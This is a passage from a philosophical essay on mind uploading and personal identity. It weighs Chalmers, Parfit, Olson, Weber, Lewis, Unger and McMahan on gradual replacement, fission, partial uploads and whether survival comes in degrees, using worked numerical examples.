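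1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If that is true, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave can survive it over 100 months, it is hard to see why he could not survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. In the limit, the surgeons replace his whole brain at once. If Dave survives that, he survives instant destructive uploading, which contradicts the conclusion of the DigiDave argument.

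Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that people would survive the gradual kind.

The early steps of the gradual argument are enough to show that someone with a hybrid brain is still the same person. If a device has replaced 1% of Ruth's brain, the argument requires only that Dave₁ is Dave, which almost nobody disputes. But the argument from DigiDave applies in full to an incomplete emulation, and the emulation's missing faculties make it less like the original than DigiDave is.

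### Where the theories of identity part ways

On psychological views, a later person is Dave if the two are psychologically continuous, meaning that an overlapping chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits links them, with the later states depending on the earlier ones. On biological views, Dave lasts as long as a particular living organism or brain does. According to Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory (1981), Dave is whichever later being continues him most closely, as long as it is close enough. Some philosophers think identity is a further fact beyond these connections, perhaps the presence of a soul.

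| View | The argument from DigiDave | The argument from gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching | It fails at line 2, because DigiDave is Dave if he is the only successor | Dave survives, even if the replacement is instant |
| Closest continuer | It fails at line 2, because DigiDave is the closest continuer once BioDave is gone | Dave survives, even if the replacement is instant |
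| People are organisms | It succeeds | Dave survives as long as his body lives, but he never moves to a computer |
| People need a continuing brain to support their minds | It succeeds | Dave survives gradual replacement but not instant replacement |
| Identity is a further fact | It probably succeeds | Nobody can tell whether Dave survives |

Psychological theorists usually add the rule against branching because one person cannot be identical with two. The philosopher Eric Olson shows an awkward consequence of this rule in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*. After a nondestructive scan, both BioDave and DigiDave are psychologically continuous with Dave. Taken strictly, the rule implies that neither of them is Dave, so a harmless scan has killed him. Martians could be scanning people now and ending their existence without anyone noticing.

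A psychological theorist could reply that when two candidates have equal claims to be the original person, the one with the living body is that person. This is roughly the result the closest-continuer theory gives. Olson objects that if Dave can survive without his body, it is unclear why having it should matter only when there is a rival candidate.

Chalmers thinks someone who is optimistic about surviving uploading would do better to treat nondestructive uploading as fission, in which one person splits into two. Dave would survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either. Similarly, about one early human embryo in 200 splits into identical twins, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre. Neither twin is numerically identical with the embryo, and it is hard to say whether the embryo survived.

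### Small steps and Lego bricks

The gradual argument has the form of the puzzle of the heap. A critic can accept that each step is harmless and still deny that Dave₁₀₀ is Dave, if they think identity has borderline cases or survival comes in degrees. Chalmers replies that the same objection would apply to ordinary life, since the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years and few people think this is gradually killing them. If replacing a single neuron could end a person's existence, the everyday death of neurons might too.

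Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, replies that someone could probably survive having 1% of their brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries. It does not follow that they could survive having a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, Chalmers's circuits keep the brain working, but Weir says this supports the argument only if functional continuity preserves identity, which is what Chalmers set out to prove.

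The Lego example shows that surviving the early steps does not guarantee surviving the later ones. But it doesn't show that function is irrelevant, since the obvious reason a person could not survive with a Lego brain is that it would not work. Real devices fall between a perfect circuit and a brick. If each one did slightly less than the tissue it replaced, Dave₅₀ might differ a good deal from Dave, and the argument would be weaker at each step.

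Chalmers also argues from the stream of consciousness. If Dave stays awake throughout, replacing a few neurons will not interrupt his experience, so there is one continuous stream and the same person survives. Weir reports an objection by Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider that there might be experience at every moment, but the early experiences could be Dave's and the later ones a new person's. A stream without gaps does not rule this out, and if "continuous" means that the experiences all belong to one person, Chalmers has assumed his conclusion.

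### Does the speed of replacement matter?

Many people think they could survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argue that holding both views is unjustified. To connect the two methods, they imagine an instant replacement, which works like nanotransfer except that all the prosthetic neurons take over at once when someone flips a master switch. They also suppose that scan-and-copy would produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom.

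Scan-and-copy then differs from instant replacement mainly in distance. But every method involves some distance, because a prosthetic neuron cannot occupy the same spot as the living one, and its centre would be 10 to 100 micrometres away. Wiley and Koene ask why a person should survive a jump of micrometres but not one of metres. A sharp limit would be arbitrary. If survival faded with distance instead, two brains identical atom for atom would contain different proportions of Dave.

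They add that the tiny jumps of all the neurons total hundreds or thousands of kilometres. This sum is less impressive than it sounds. If 50,000 people in a stadium each move half a metre to the next seat, their movements add up to 25 kilometres, but the crowd is still in the stadium.

Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Replacing all of a person's neurons in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 every second, and doing it in one day would mean a million every second. Wiley and Koene see no point on this scale where the person would plausibly stop surviving. They conclude that it is simplest to treat all three methods alike, and they think people would survive all of them. They deny that this is another version of the heap puzzle, because everyone agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, whereas the question here is whether the two ends of the scale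 differ at all.

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, the philosopher Clas Weber replies that people already accept that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. If mechanics replace a car's worn parts over twenty years, the owner still has the same car, but if they throw away every part in one day and assemble the same model from new ones, the owner has a new car.

Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its own later states. A chair is here today largely because it was here yesterday. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled to dust and someone put every particle back in place, Weber thinks the result would be a replica, because the old statue would not have caused the new one in the right way. This is also a reply to the point about identical products, since two objects can match atom for atom and have different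 histories.

He measures immanent causation by the share of an object's current parts that are old. A new part counts as old once it has spent some time working with the rest. Let N be the number of parts, r the number replaced in each unit of time, and τ the time a new part needs to become old. While replacement continues at a steady rate, the share of old parts is

L = 1 − rτ/N

In Weber's example, an object has 100 parts and a new part takes three units of time to become old. L is 97% at one replacement per unit of time, 85% at five, and 70% at ten. If all the parts change at once, L is zero.

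For a brain, L depends heavily on τ. If a new neuron took a day to become an old part, replacing all 86 billion neurons over 100 days would keep L at about 99%, but replacing them in one day would bring it to almost zero by the end. If a new neuron took only an hour, even the one-day replacement would keep L at about 96%. Weber gives no reason to prefer a particular value of τ, and it is hard to see what experiment would provide one.

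This model is less of a problem for a device that replaces one region. The hippocampus contains well under 1% of the brain's neurons, so even if surgeons replaced all of it in an afternoon, L would remain above 99%. That supports the view that the patient still has the same brain. But the model counts every neuron equally, so it doesn't measure how much the patient has lost.

Weber's argument also depends on the claim that a person survives only if the same brain, or the same "mental hardware", keeps supporting their mind. A psychological theorist who thinks psychological continuity can have any cause could agree that instant replacement produces a second brain and still think the person survives. Weber claims only that it is reasonable to prefer gradual replacement. He also accepts that somewhere between slow and instant replacement there must be either a sharp boundary or a range of cases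 in which it is indeterminate whether the person survives. He thinks the same is true of cars and trees.

### If people are animals

Olson thinks uploading fails because people are material things, and a material thing cannot continue to exist unless some of its matter carries over from one moment to the next. It can replace all its atoms gradually, as living bodies do, but not all at once. Uploading transfers only information, so he concludes that it cannot move a person, just as a telegraph cannot send a dog.

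Olson adds that people appear to be animals. Someone looking in a mirror sees a living organism of exactly their own size and shape. A scanner might leave this organism unharmed, injure it or destroy it, but would not turn it into a program. He thinks the same would be true if people were brains.

He also describes two societies that have the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before his death. The British society wants to question a replica, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract tourists. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan. If running it were enough to bring back Wittgenstein, there would be no difference between bringing him back and making a copy.

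If Olson is right about what people are, Ruth would survive with an artificial hippocampus. She would be the same living animal with a device in her head, just as she would be the same animal with a pacemaker. Her identity would not depend on how well the device worked, or on whether it worked at all. This fits the case of H.M., who lost most of his hippocampus and was obviously still Henry Molaison. If the device sent its processing to an outside computer, part of Ruth's remembering might happen there, but Ruth herself would still be where her body is.

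The verdict becomes harder to accept as more of the brain is replaced. Suppose that engineers replace Ruth's whole brain over ten years with a computer that controls her living body. Weber notes that on the standard biological view she could survive this, because the brain is not essential to the organism. If her body then dies of heart failure while the computer keeps running, Ruth has died on Olson's view, even if the computer continues her conversation without a pause.

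Weber gives the strongest reason for resisting this. If surgeons could destroy all of someone's body except the brain, and keep the brain working normally, the person's mental life would continue. Most people would say the person had survived in a much reduced form. If so, survival depends on whatever supports the mind, and the dispute is again about whether silicon can support it.

### Books and paintings

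An optimist can also deny that people are material things. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading a person is possible only if minds are abstract objects, like novels and unlike paintings. A novel survives a library fire if other copies exist, but a photograph does not save a painting that burns in a museum. A fax machine likewise sends what is written on a sheet of paper and leaves the sheet where it was.

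On the view that minds are abstract, every upload of Ruth would be Ruth in the way that every copy of *Moby-Dick* is *Moby-Dick*, and two uploads would be no more puzzling than two copies of a novel. Goldwater points out that this view is incompatible with the usual theories of identity, including the psychological ones, because they treat each mind as a unique particular. He does not decide whether minds are abstract.

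Olson cannot take seriously the idea that people are patterns. He argues that if many objects can share a pattern, the pattern does not change, whereas people wake up and fall asleep. Goldwater replies that authors can revise a novel, not just one copy of it, and that the physical things that embody a pattern can do whatever the pattern cannot.

He also denies that gradual uploading is uploading. Replacing Dave's neurons one by one does not transmit him anywhere, just as replacing the fibres in a sheet of paper one by one does not fax it. The result is a cyborg, a being with living and artificial parts. Weber considers this a dispute about words, since gradual replacement could still extend a life. But the distinction is useful for partial uploads. Surviving as an incomplete emulation apparently requires minds to be abstract, while surviving with a hybrid brain does not, because the person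 isn't being transmitted.

The comparison with books also suggests a problem that Goldwater does not discuss. An incomplete emulation is like an abridged edition. A novel that loses a few commas is still the same novel, but a single chapter printed separately is only part of it. Someone who thinks of Ruth as an abstract pattern still has to say how much of the pattern a copy may leave out.

### What philosophers believe

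According to Chalmers, the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers found that 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view. Asked about a teletransporter like Parfit's, 38% viewed using it as survival and 31% as death. The survey did not mention uploading.

| View of identity in 2009 | Teletransport is survival | Teletransport is death |
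|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 33% | 47% |

A psychological theorist can consistently call teletransport death, as the 22% do, if they think, like Weber, that a person survives only while the same brain supports their mind.

The 2020 survey was larger, with 1,785 respondents. The psychological view was supported by 44%, the biological view by 19% and the further-fact view by 15%. On the teletransporter, 35% chose survival and 40% chose death. The difference from the earlier survey does not show that philosophers became more pessimistic, because the 2020 survey covered a wider range of departments and its main results left out people who had skipped a question. PhilPapers made separate comparisons using similar departments, the same departments and the same people.

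PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists the new question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About 27% of respondents chose survival and 54% chose death. According to a blog post, SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), respondents who thought they would survive teletransport tended to think they would survive uploading too.

Fewer respondents chose survival for uploading than for teletransport, probably because the teletransporter produces a living human being. Some may have chosen death because they doubted that a digital emulation would be conscious, not because they thought it would be a different conscious person. The question is also ambiguous, since "brain replaced by digital emulation" could describe either scan-and-copy or gradual replacement, which Weber and many others would judge differently.

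### When a person divides unevenly

Neither survey asked about a person who ends up partly in a computer and partly in a living brain. Philosophers' usual examples of fission involve two equally good successors, such as two complete uploads or two matching halves of a brain. A partial upload could produce two successors with different faculties.

Suppose a disease is destroying the left side of Ruth's brain. Over a year, engineers transfer the functions of the affected tissue to a computer linked to the rest of her brain by radio. The computer eventually handles her language, her general knowledge and most of her memories of events. She still uses her living brain tissue to recognise faces, enjoy music, feel fear and affection, and control her body. While the link works, she has one hybrid brain and there is only one candidate for being Ruth.

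Then the link fails permanently. The engineers give the computer a voice and simulate the signals it used to receive from her living brain. It talks fluently about the boy who cried on her first day of teaching, but does not feel sorry for him. The woman in the living body cannot speak or remember the boy, but she hums along to the radio and smiles when her sister comes in.

| View | Who is Ruth after the link fails? |
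|---|---|
| People are organisms | The living woman, however much the computer remembers |
| A continuing brain must support the mind | Possibly both, since each contains old parts of the hybrid brain |
| Psychological continuity without branching | Whichever has enough of her mind, but neither if both do |
| Closest continuer | Whichever continues her more closely, or neither if they tie |
| Further fact | At most one, and no test could show which |
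| People are made up of stages in time | Both, because two people shared one body and brain until the link failed |
| Minds are abstract objects | Perhaps both, as two incomplete copies |

If being the same person requires a continuing brain, it matters how the computer was made. Engineers replaced the tissue gradually, so by Weber's standard the computer had become an established part of Ruth's brain before the link failed. The hybrid brain then split in two. If they had built the computer from a scan instead, only the living woman would have the right causal history. Weber does not discuss this kind of split, and his account would need another rule to handle it.

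The psychological view leads to a stranger result. Parfit suggested that psychological connections are strong enough for identity if at least half the usual number hold from one day to the next. Let c be the share of Ruth's connections that the computer keeps, and b the share that the living woman keeps. If each connection goes to one successor or the other, then

b + c ≤ 1

The computer and the living woman can both reach a half only if each has exactly half. If the split is uneven, at most one successor has enough, so the rule against branching doesn't apply. For example, the computer is Ruth if it has 60% and the living woman has 40%.

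With copying, both successors can keep the same psychological connections, so their shares can total more than 100%. Suppose that engineers scan Ruth when she is already ill, and the living woman keeps 60% of the connections while the computer keeps 80%. Both have enough to qualify as Ruth, so neither is Ruth. But if the disease destroys more of the living woman's memories before the copy starts running, and she falls to 40%, the computer is Ruth. On this view, damage to the living woman brings Ruth back into existence as the computer. A psychological theorist could avoid this by identifying Ruth with whichever successor keeps more connections, which amounts to adopting the closest-continuer theory.

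That theory gives an answer whenever one successor is clearly closer, but closeness is hard to measure here. Someone has to decide whether remembering forty years of teaching counts for more than loving her sister. The answer also depends on what happens to the other successor. If the living woman is the closer continuer, the computer is not Ruth, but it would have been Ruth if the woman had died on the day the link failed.

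### Is identity what matters?

Parfit thought that such puzzles show people are wrong to care about identity itself. Both the psychological and the physical views reduce identity to connections that can hold to different degrees. Weir reports two reasons Parfit gave for thinking that identity does not matter if such a view is correct.

Parfit gave two arguments that identity is not what matters in survival. The first is that the line between enough continuity and too little is partly arbitrary, so nothing important can depend on it. The second supposes that having a single upload is as good as ordinary survival. Making another upload on a different computer does not change the first, but under the rule against branching, the original person would no longer exist. Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" He concluded that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity,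 which he called relation R. Both uploads would have this relation to the original person.

Parfit's reasoning still applies to Ruth's uneven split, although it isn't a double success because each successor lacks something important. Suppose she had promised to attend a former pupil's wedding. The living woman can go, though she doesn't know whose wedding it is, and the computer remembers the pupil but cannot dance. Parfit would say that once we have described what each of them can remember, feel and do, asking which one is really Ruth adds nothing. Her reasons to care about each would depend on what that successor had kept.

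Olson tests this with a thought experiment in which kidnappers scan a man's brain without harming it, create a conscious computer person who is psychologically just like him, and let him choose which of the two they will torture. If psychological continuity were all that mattered, the man should be indifferent. Olson says that, from a selfish point of view, he would much rather they tortured the computer person, but he admits he might be mistaken about what is in his own interest.

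In Ruth's case, the same intuition could favour either the living woman or the computer. If she were told about the torture before the split, she might fear more for the living woman, who has her body and her capacity for fear. But only the computer would remember dreading it. People may also react more strongly to the living woman's torture because they find pain easier to imagine in a living body, even if the computer could suffer just as much. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes a broader worry that these scenarios are so far from ordinary life that people's judgements about them are little better than guesses.

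Abandoning identity is a problem for anyone who wants to live on as an upload. Weir argues that enthusiasts rely on two incompatible ideas. The first is that people should want to upload to escape death, which assumes that it matters whether the future person is really them. The second is that uploading is possible because a person is only a pattern of memories and traits. If Parfit is right, the second idea removes much of the reason for wanting to survive.

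Ernest Sosa answers that people could start valuing psychological continuity as much as they now value identity. Someone who loves cubes, and then learns that cubes are solids with six square faces, should not stop loving them. Weir instead compares the discovery to learning that amethyst is only violet quartz. Someone who had valued the stone because they thought it prevented drunkenness would have good reason to value it less. Which comparison fits depends on whether people value their future because of what they think a self is, or just value the memories, plans and relationships that continue, and many people probably do some of both.

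David Lewis tried to preserve the link between identity and continuity by treating people as made up of stages. In his view, two people had shared Ruth's life all along, and both survive the split. Weir describes Parfit's objection, which supposes that one successor soon dies while the other lives for decades. Before the split, the short-lived person is psychologically continuous with someone in the distant future, even though they themselves will be dead by then. Lewis conceded that in such cases continuity can hold without identity. He also accepted that his cutoff for how much continuity makes one person is more or less arbitrary.

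Weir adds that, on Parfit's view, these connections matter less as they weaken. Someone who accepts that view should therefore prefer the procedure that changes least. That favours a small, accurate device in a living brain over a stand-alone copy with missing faculties, even if the result of either would count as the same person.

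## Whether survival can come in degrees

Weir's advice to choose the procedure that changes least assumes that one future can contain more of a person than another. Ordinary speech rarely allows for such degrees, and most people think that Ruth either wakes up after an operation or does not. Parfit argued in *Personal identity* (1971) that only the logic of the word "same" is all-or-nothing, while the facts that make someone the same person are a matter of degree.

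### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit starts with direct psychological connections, such as Ruth remembering an experience she had, carrying out an intention she formed last week, or keeping the same belief, desire or trait. Psychological connectedness is the holding of these connections, and there may be several thousand between two days or only one. Psychological continuity, on which psychological views of identity rely, is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Ruth at seventy may remember nothing of a particular week when she was twenty, but she is continuous with her younger self if each day in between was strongly connected to the day before.

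A theory of identity needs the chains because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Ruth today is strongly connected to Ruth yesterday, who was strongly connected to Ruth the day before, and so on, but this does not make her strongly connected to Ruth fifty years ago.

Parfit calls connectedness strong when the number of direct connections is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in nearly every actual life. He admits that there are many ways to count, and he would give more weight to distinctive connections, which differ from one person to another. Two strangers both remember how to speak English, but that does not make either of them partly the other. Connectedness comes in degrees, but Parfit points out in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that with a threshold of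 this kind continuity does not, because a chain either has the required strength throughout or does not.

The connections also need the right kind of cause. In one of Parfit's examples, a climber is knocked unconscious, and a companion later tells him what he shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but his impression comes from the companion's report, so it is not a memory. An imitation of Ruth built from her letters is in the same position when it describes the boy who cried. Parfit thinks that any cause will do for what matters in survival, so accurate recollections drawn from a letter would count. Even on this view, an invented childhood scene adds no connection, because nobody had the experience.

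### A worked example

These numbers are invented to show how the definitions work. Suppose Ruth has 1,000 connections and keeps 990 of them over an ordinary day. The threshold for strong connectedness is then half of that, or 495.

Surgeons replace her brain in 100 steps, one a day. Each step destroys some connections at random, and new ones make up the number, so the total stays at 1,000. Ignore ordinary forgetting for the moment. If each step keeps a share s of the connections, the number of original ones left after n steps is

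1,000 × sⁿ

| Steps completed | Original connections left if each step keeps 99.5% | Original connections left if each step keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 995 | 990 |
| 25 | 882 | 778 |
| 50 | 778 | 605 |
| 75 | 687 | 471 |
| 100 | 606 | 366 |

With the better devices, the woman at the end is still strongly connected to the Ruth who entered the hospital. With the worse ones, every step keeps 990 connections, twice the threshold for strong connectedness, so the chain of strong connections is unbroken and she is psychologically continuous with Ruth. But from step 70 onwards, she is no longer strongly connected to the Ruth who entered the hospital.

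The worse devices destroy ten connections a day, as many as a person loses on an ordinary day. But what people forget overnight is mostly trivial and recent, such as what they had for lunch, and their older memories and traits remain. The devices' random errors also destroy connections that would have lasted a lifetime. This is why a person is almost unchanged after 100 ordinary days but not after 100 of these steps.

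Ordinary life produces the same result over decades. Parfit says he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier. If Ruth's lasting connections halved every twenty years, she would be down to 366 after about 29 years. The hospital would have put her through three decades of change in little more than three months, and few people think ageing three decades kills anyone. However, ageing replaces old connections with new ones that come from living, whereas Ruth's new ones come from faulty equipment. On the narrowest version of the psychological view, which requires normal causes, tampering with the brain breaks continuity of character even if the same amount of natural change would not.

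The threshold also has the odd consequence that survival can depend on how quickly connections are lost. Suppose one operation would leave Ruth with 490 of her connections by the evening. That is below 495, so the chain breaks. If surgeons spread the same damage over two days, keeping 70% each day, she has 700 original connections after the first day and 490 after the second. Each day is above the threshold, so the chain holds. Ruth loses just as much either way, but under this definition she survives only the two-day schedule.

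This measure gives a strange result for the copy of Ruth that cannot form lasting memories. Because its connections never change, after twenty years it would be as close to Ruth on the day of the scan as it was after one hour, while the living Ruth would have drifted much further. So the measure favours the copy, although it stays close because it cannot learn anything. Parfit describes nearly the opposite predicament, in which someone knows that in two days' time they will remember only what happens tomorrow. Their chain of memory would be unbroken, but Parfit thinks most people would deeply regret losing all their earlier memories. He concludes that connectedness and continuity both matter, and knows of no argument that either matters more.

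### What a count leaves out

Suppose that 400 of Ruth's connections are memories of particular events, and another 400 make up her moral character, including her honesty, patience and sense of what she owes other people. One disease would destroy the first group, and another would destroy the second. Either would leave 600 connections, so by Parfit's count the two resulting patients would be equally close to the original Ruth. But the first would still be kind, though unable to recall any lesson she taught, while the second would remember every pupil and be willing to cheat them.

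Weights could repair this. If kᵢ is 1 when connection i survives and 0 when it does not, and wᵢ is its importance, the degree of connectedness is

C = Σ wᵢkᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Choosing the weights is then difficult, and psychologists' evidence about the traits people care about most is only a starting point. Jeff McMahan's account of what unites a mental life goes somewhat beyond counting. According to a review of his book *The Ethics of Killing*, psychological unity depends on the proportion of mental life that continues, its richness, and how far a person's mental states refer to one another. By the last criterion, losing a memory that many of Ruth's other attitudes refer to would matter more than losing an isolated one.

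Parfit also rejects the idea that keeping half the connections is half as good as ordinary survival. He thinks a future person's value to someone living now depends both on how connected the two are and on whether the future person has features the present one values. If hypnosis removed his laziness, his untidiness, his fear of flying, his addiction to nicotine and all his memories of a wretched life, he would lose many connections and be glad of it. He makes the same point with an imaginary world in which two people can fuse into one. A socialist who lives for Wagner's music should dread fusing with a conservative who hates it, since their opposed passions would cancel out. Another fusion might involve just as much change but be welcome.

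This makes it harder for others to rank partial uploads. Ruth might prefer a copy without her depression to a perfect copy, even though the perfect copy would be more connected to her. But a copy without her impatience might horrify her if she thought her impatience got the school its library.

### Three ranges of cases

The philosopher Bernard Williams's argument against the psychological view still persuades many people. In it, a surgeon tells a man that he will soon be in agony, but that before the pain starts the surgeon will replace his memories and character with Napoleon's. Most people in his place would find no comfort in the replacement and would still expect to feel the pain, and to be badly confused as well.

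Parfit turns the story into a long series of operations, which he calls the Psychological Spectrum. In the first, the surgeon flips one switch, and the patient loses a few memories and gains a few of Napoleon's. In the last, none of his psychology remains. No single switch seems enough to end the patient's life, so he seems to survive even the last operation.

In the Physical Spectrum, scientists replace a growing share of the cells in the patient's brain and body with exact living duplicates, from 1% to 50% to 99%, without changing the patient's psychology. At the far end, they destroy the whole body and build a replica. By the same reasoning, no small increase in the share replaced makes the difference between survival and death, so the patient survives complete replacement. Someone could accept both results and say that either physical or psychological continuity is enough for survival.

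Parfit's Combined Spectrum rules out the view that the patient survives in every case. Scientists replace some of the patient's cells with cells made from a blueprint of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty, rather than with duplicates. As the share of replaced cells rises, the person who wakes up has less of the patient's body and memories and more of Garbo's. At the far end, the scientists destroy the patient and make a Garbo out of new matter, and the patient has clearly not survived. Parfit says this leaves two options. Either there is a sharp line somewhere in the series, where a few cells and one more psychological change make the difference between life and death, or the question "will that be me?" has no answer in the middle cases.

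Parfit thinks the second option is easier to believe, and compares people to clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and some years later a few members start one with the same name and rules. If no rule says how the old club could resume, there may be no answer to whether this is the same club, even if we know everything that happened. Parfit calls such a question empty, because its two answers describe the same events.

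Partial uploads fall at different places on these spectrums. If silicon could replace neurons as well as Parfit's living duplicates, a hybrid brain with perfect devices would lie on the Physical Spectrum. H.M., who had nearly all his brain but a damaged memory, was a little way along the Psychological Spectrum. Imperfect devices move a person along both at once, as in the Combined Spectrum, except that Ruth becomes less like herself without becoming like anyone else. An incomplete emulation is at the far end of the Physical Spectrum and some way along the psychological one, so anyone who thinks that physical continuity matters should rate it below a hybrid brain with the same faculties.

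### Lewis and the same person to a degree

David Lewis took people to be made of stages, brief slices that each think and talk as the person does but soon end. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) compared a person to a train, made up of all the cars coupled together. He defined a person as the largest collection of stages in which each has the right mental relations to every other. *Homunculi Are People Too!* quotes this definition and argues that it needs a small repair to cover a person who is part of a larger person.

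Lewis saw that very long lives pose a problem for his account. His example was the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years and, in Lewis's version, kept hardly any memories or opinions for more than a century or two. Stages that are too weakly related cannot all belong to one person, so with a fixed cutoff for how strong the relation must be, Methuselah is many people whose lives overlap.

The same thing happens to Ruth with the worse devices. If we count one stage before the surgery and one after each step, and treat two stages as related when they share at least 495 connections, then stages up to 69 steps apart are related and those further apart are not. The first person runs from the start to step 69, the second from step 1 to step 70, and the last from step 31 to the end, which makes 32 overlapping people. Lewis would say that people in the ward can still count one patient, since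 all the overlapping people share the stage they are looking at. This is consistent, but 32 overlapping people are a lot to accept in order to keep the ordinary way of talking.

Lewis also suggested letting the relation between stages of the same person come in degrees, as his mental relation does. Identity would still have no degrees, because nothing is partly identical with itself, but Ruth's first and last stages could belong to the same person to a degree of 0.37. This fits her case better than counting 32 people does. Parfit objected in his reply that Lewis treats the weakening of the mental relation as important only in rare cases, although it happens in every life.

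*Surviving, to Some Degree* argues that patterns in people's practical concern suggest that the same-person relation comes in continuous degrees, and it combines this view with a theory of stages. These patterns are fairly indirect evidence, though. Someone may care less about their old age because they are unsure they will reach it or because they are impatient, and neither reason would show that the old person is only partly them.

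### Unger's core psychology

The philosopher Peter Unger distinguished two parts of a person's psychology that Parfit counted together. Unger thought survival depends on core psychology, a small set of basic capacities that almost all human beings share, such as having conscious experiences, reasoning in simple ways and forming simple intentions. Memories, tastes and character traits make up a person's distinctive psychology, which may be precious but is not necessary for survival. He also thought that the brain, or something that develops from it gradually enough, must carry the core capacities without a break.

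On Unger's view, if faulty devices removed Ruth's memories and character but left her able to feel and think, she would have survived completely, though with a terrible loss. A copy made from a scan of her would not be her, even if it had all her memories. Unger's view explains why Williams's patient fears the pain, and why people go on visiting a relative with dementia as that relative, and not as someone who took over the body.

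Unger's view is weakest in holding that nothing distinctive about a person matters to whether they survive. If all that must continue is what Ruth has in common with everyone else, then the patient who ends up with Napoleon's mind has survived as fully as someone who wakes from a nap. Unger can reply that whether someone survives is a separate question from what makes survival worth having. But the second question still involves degrees, because Ruth has to ask how much of what she valued will be left. The core can also be partly lost, since a device could leave someone able to feel pain but barely able to reason.

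### McMahan on caring about one's future

McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, puts the degrees in a person's reasons for concern. He thinks the strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly certain relations will link them to themselves when it arrives. The simplest version of this would be

present interest = size of the benefit × strength of the relations

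So if a holiday after the surgery would be worth 10 to Ruth, and connectedness were the only relation that counted, her interest in it now would be about 6.1 with the better devices and 3.7 with the worse ones.

McMahan calls these links the prudential unity relations. They include modified versions of Parfit's connectedness and continuity. For McMahan, two mental states are connected only if they are states of the same functioning brain tissue. On this view, a person whose body was going to be destroyed and perfectly replicated would have no self-interested reason to care about the replica's future. A perfect upload of Ruth would therefore give her nothing to look forward to, and an incomplete one would be no worse in this respect. In a hybrid brain, the connections that a device carries would count only if the device could become part of the same brain, as Weber's model allows when replacement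 is slow.

McMahan adds the continuity of consciousness, meaning that the brain keeps its capacity for consciousness. Suppose someone erased all his memories, beliefs and desires while his brain remained conscious, and then tortured his body. He thinks it would be rational to fear the torture, although no psychological connection would remain. It seems to him that the same continuity supports much weaker concern, if any, about later pleasures. On this view, a patient facing severe loss from a bad device might reasonably insist on good pain relief afterwards but care very little about later pleasures.

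McMahan also uses the account to judge how bad a death is, based on how much good life the person loses and how strongly they would have been related to their future self. This explains why a young adult's death seems a greater misfortune than a fetus's, even though the fetus loses more years. It also implies that if Ruth knew the surgery would leave few of her connections intact, dying the night before it would be a smaller loss to her than dying the night before a routine operation.

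Parfit argued that it is not irrational to care less about a distant future self because fewer connections lead to it. Even so, a surgeon must take into account the interests of a patient who will wake up with a damaged mind, because those interests will be at full strength then. McMahan gave a similar explanation of why it is wrong to injure a fetus that has almost no present interest in its later life. He now thinks the explanation often fails, because a child born with a disability grows into someone whose friends, work and values would not have existed without it, and who may have no reason to regret it. The same could be true of someone who has lived with a device for twenty years.

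### Will that pain be mine?

Williams's patient would reject all talk of degrees. If someone is going to be in agony tomorrow, either the patient will feel it or he will not, and hearing that the sufferer will be 37% him doesn't help him decide whether to be afraid. Parfit states the objection fairly. He can imagine being only partly in agony, if he drifts in and out of consciousness, but if someone is fully conscious of the pain, it is hard to see how that person could be partly him.

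He replies that the pain and the person who feels it are both complete, but that person's relation to the patient today comes in degrees. Demanding a yes or no answer assumes a further fact about who owns the pain. Parfit (1982) argues that imaginary cases reveal how deeply most people believe in such a fact, although these cases do not show that it exists.

Richard Swinburne believes that there is always a definite answer to whether a person survives. Roderick Chisholm likewise held that after a person divides, there is a definite answer to which successor they are, even if all the normal tests fail. Parfit replies that if a separate entity such as a soul carried a person's memories and character, replacing brain cells with dissimilar ones should have little effect until some critical point, when the whole psychology would suddenly vanish. Nobody has replaced brain cells in this way, but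 what we know of the brain suggests that memories and traits would disappear a few at a time. The amnesic patient H.M., for example, lost one kind of memory but kept his wit and manners.

A believer in souls can answer that the soul carries only identity, while memory and character depend on the brain. This avoids the prediction, but then no experiment could find the sharp line in the Combined Spectrum. The patient would have to believe that one more switch will decide whether he lives or dies, even though the resulting person will give exactly the same account of himself either way.

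Swinburne's second argument is harder to answer. He says that if survival is only physical and psychological continuity, "in itself surely such continuity has no value", and people should not care whether they live or die. Parfit concedes that someone could defensibly accept this conditional, give up the soul, and conclude that they have no special reason to care about their own future. He thinks it equally defensible to hold that physical and psychological connections do give such a reason, and knows of no argument that settles the matter. So although the spectra give good grounds for thinking that the facts about survival come in degrees, the case for partial survival also assumes that a larger degree is worth more to the person. Most people who value their memories and plans already make this assumption.

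### Degrees and death

Another objection is that many practical decisions need a yes or no answer. Ruth's executor has to decide whether to distribute her savings, and her sister has to decide whether to hold a funeral. If survival is a matter of degree, there seems to be no definite point at which either becomes appropriate.

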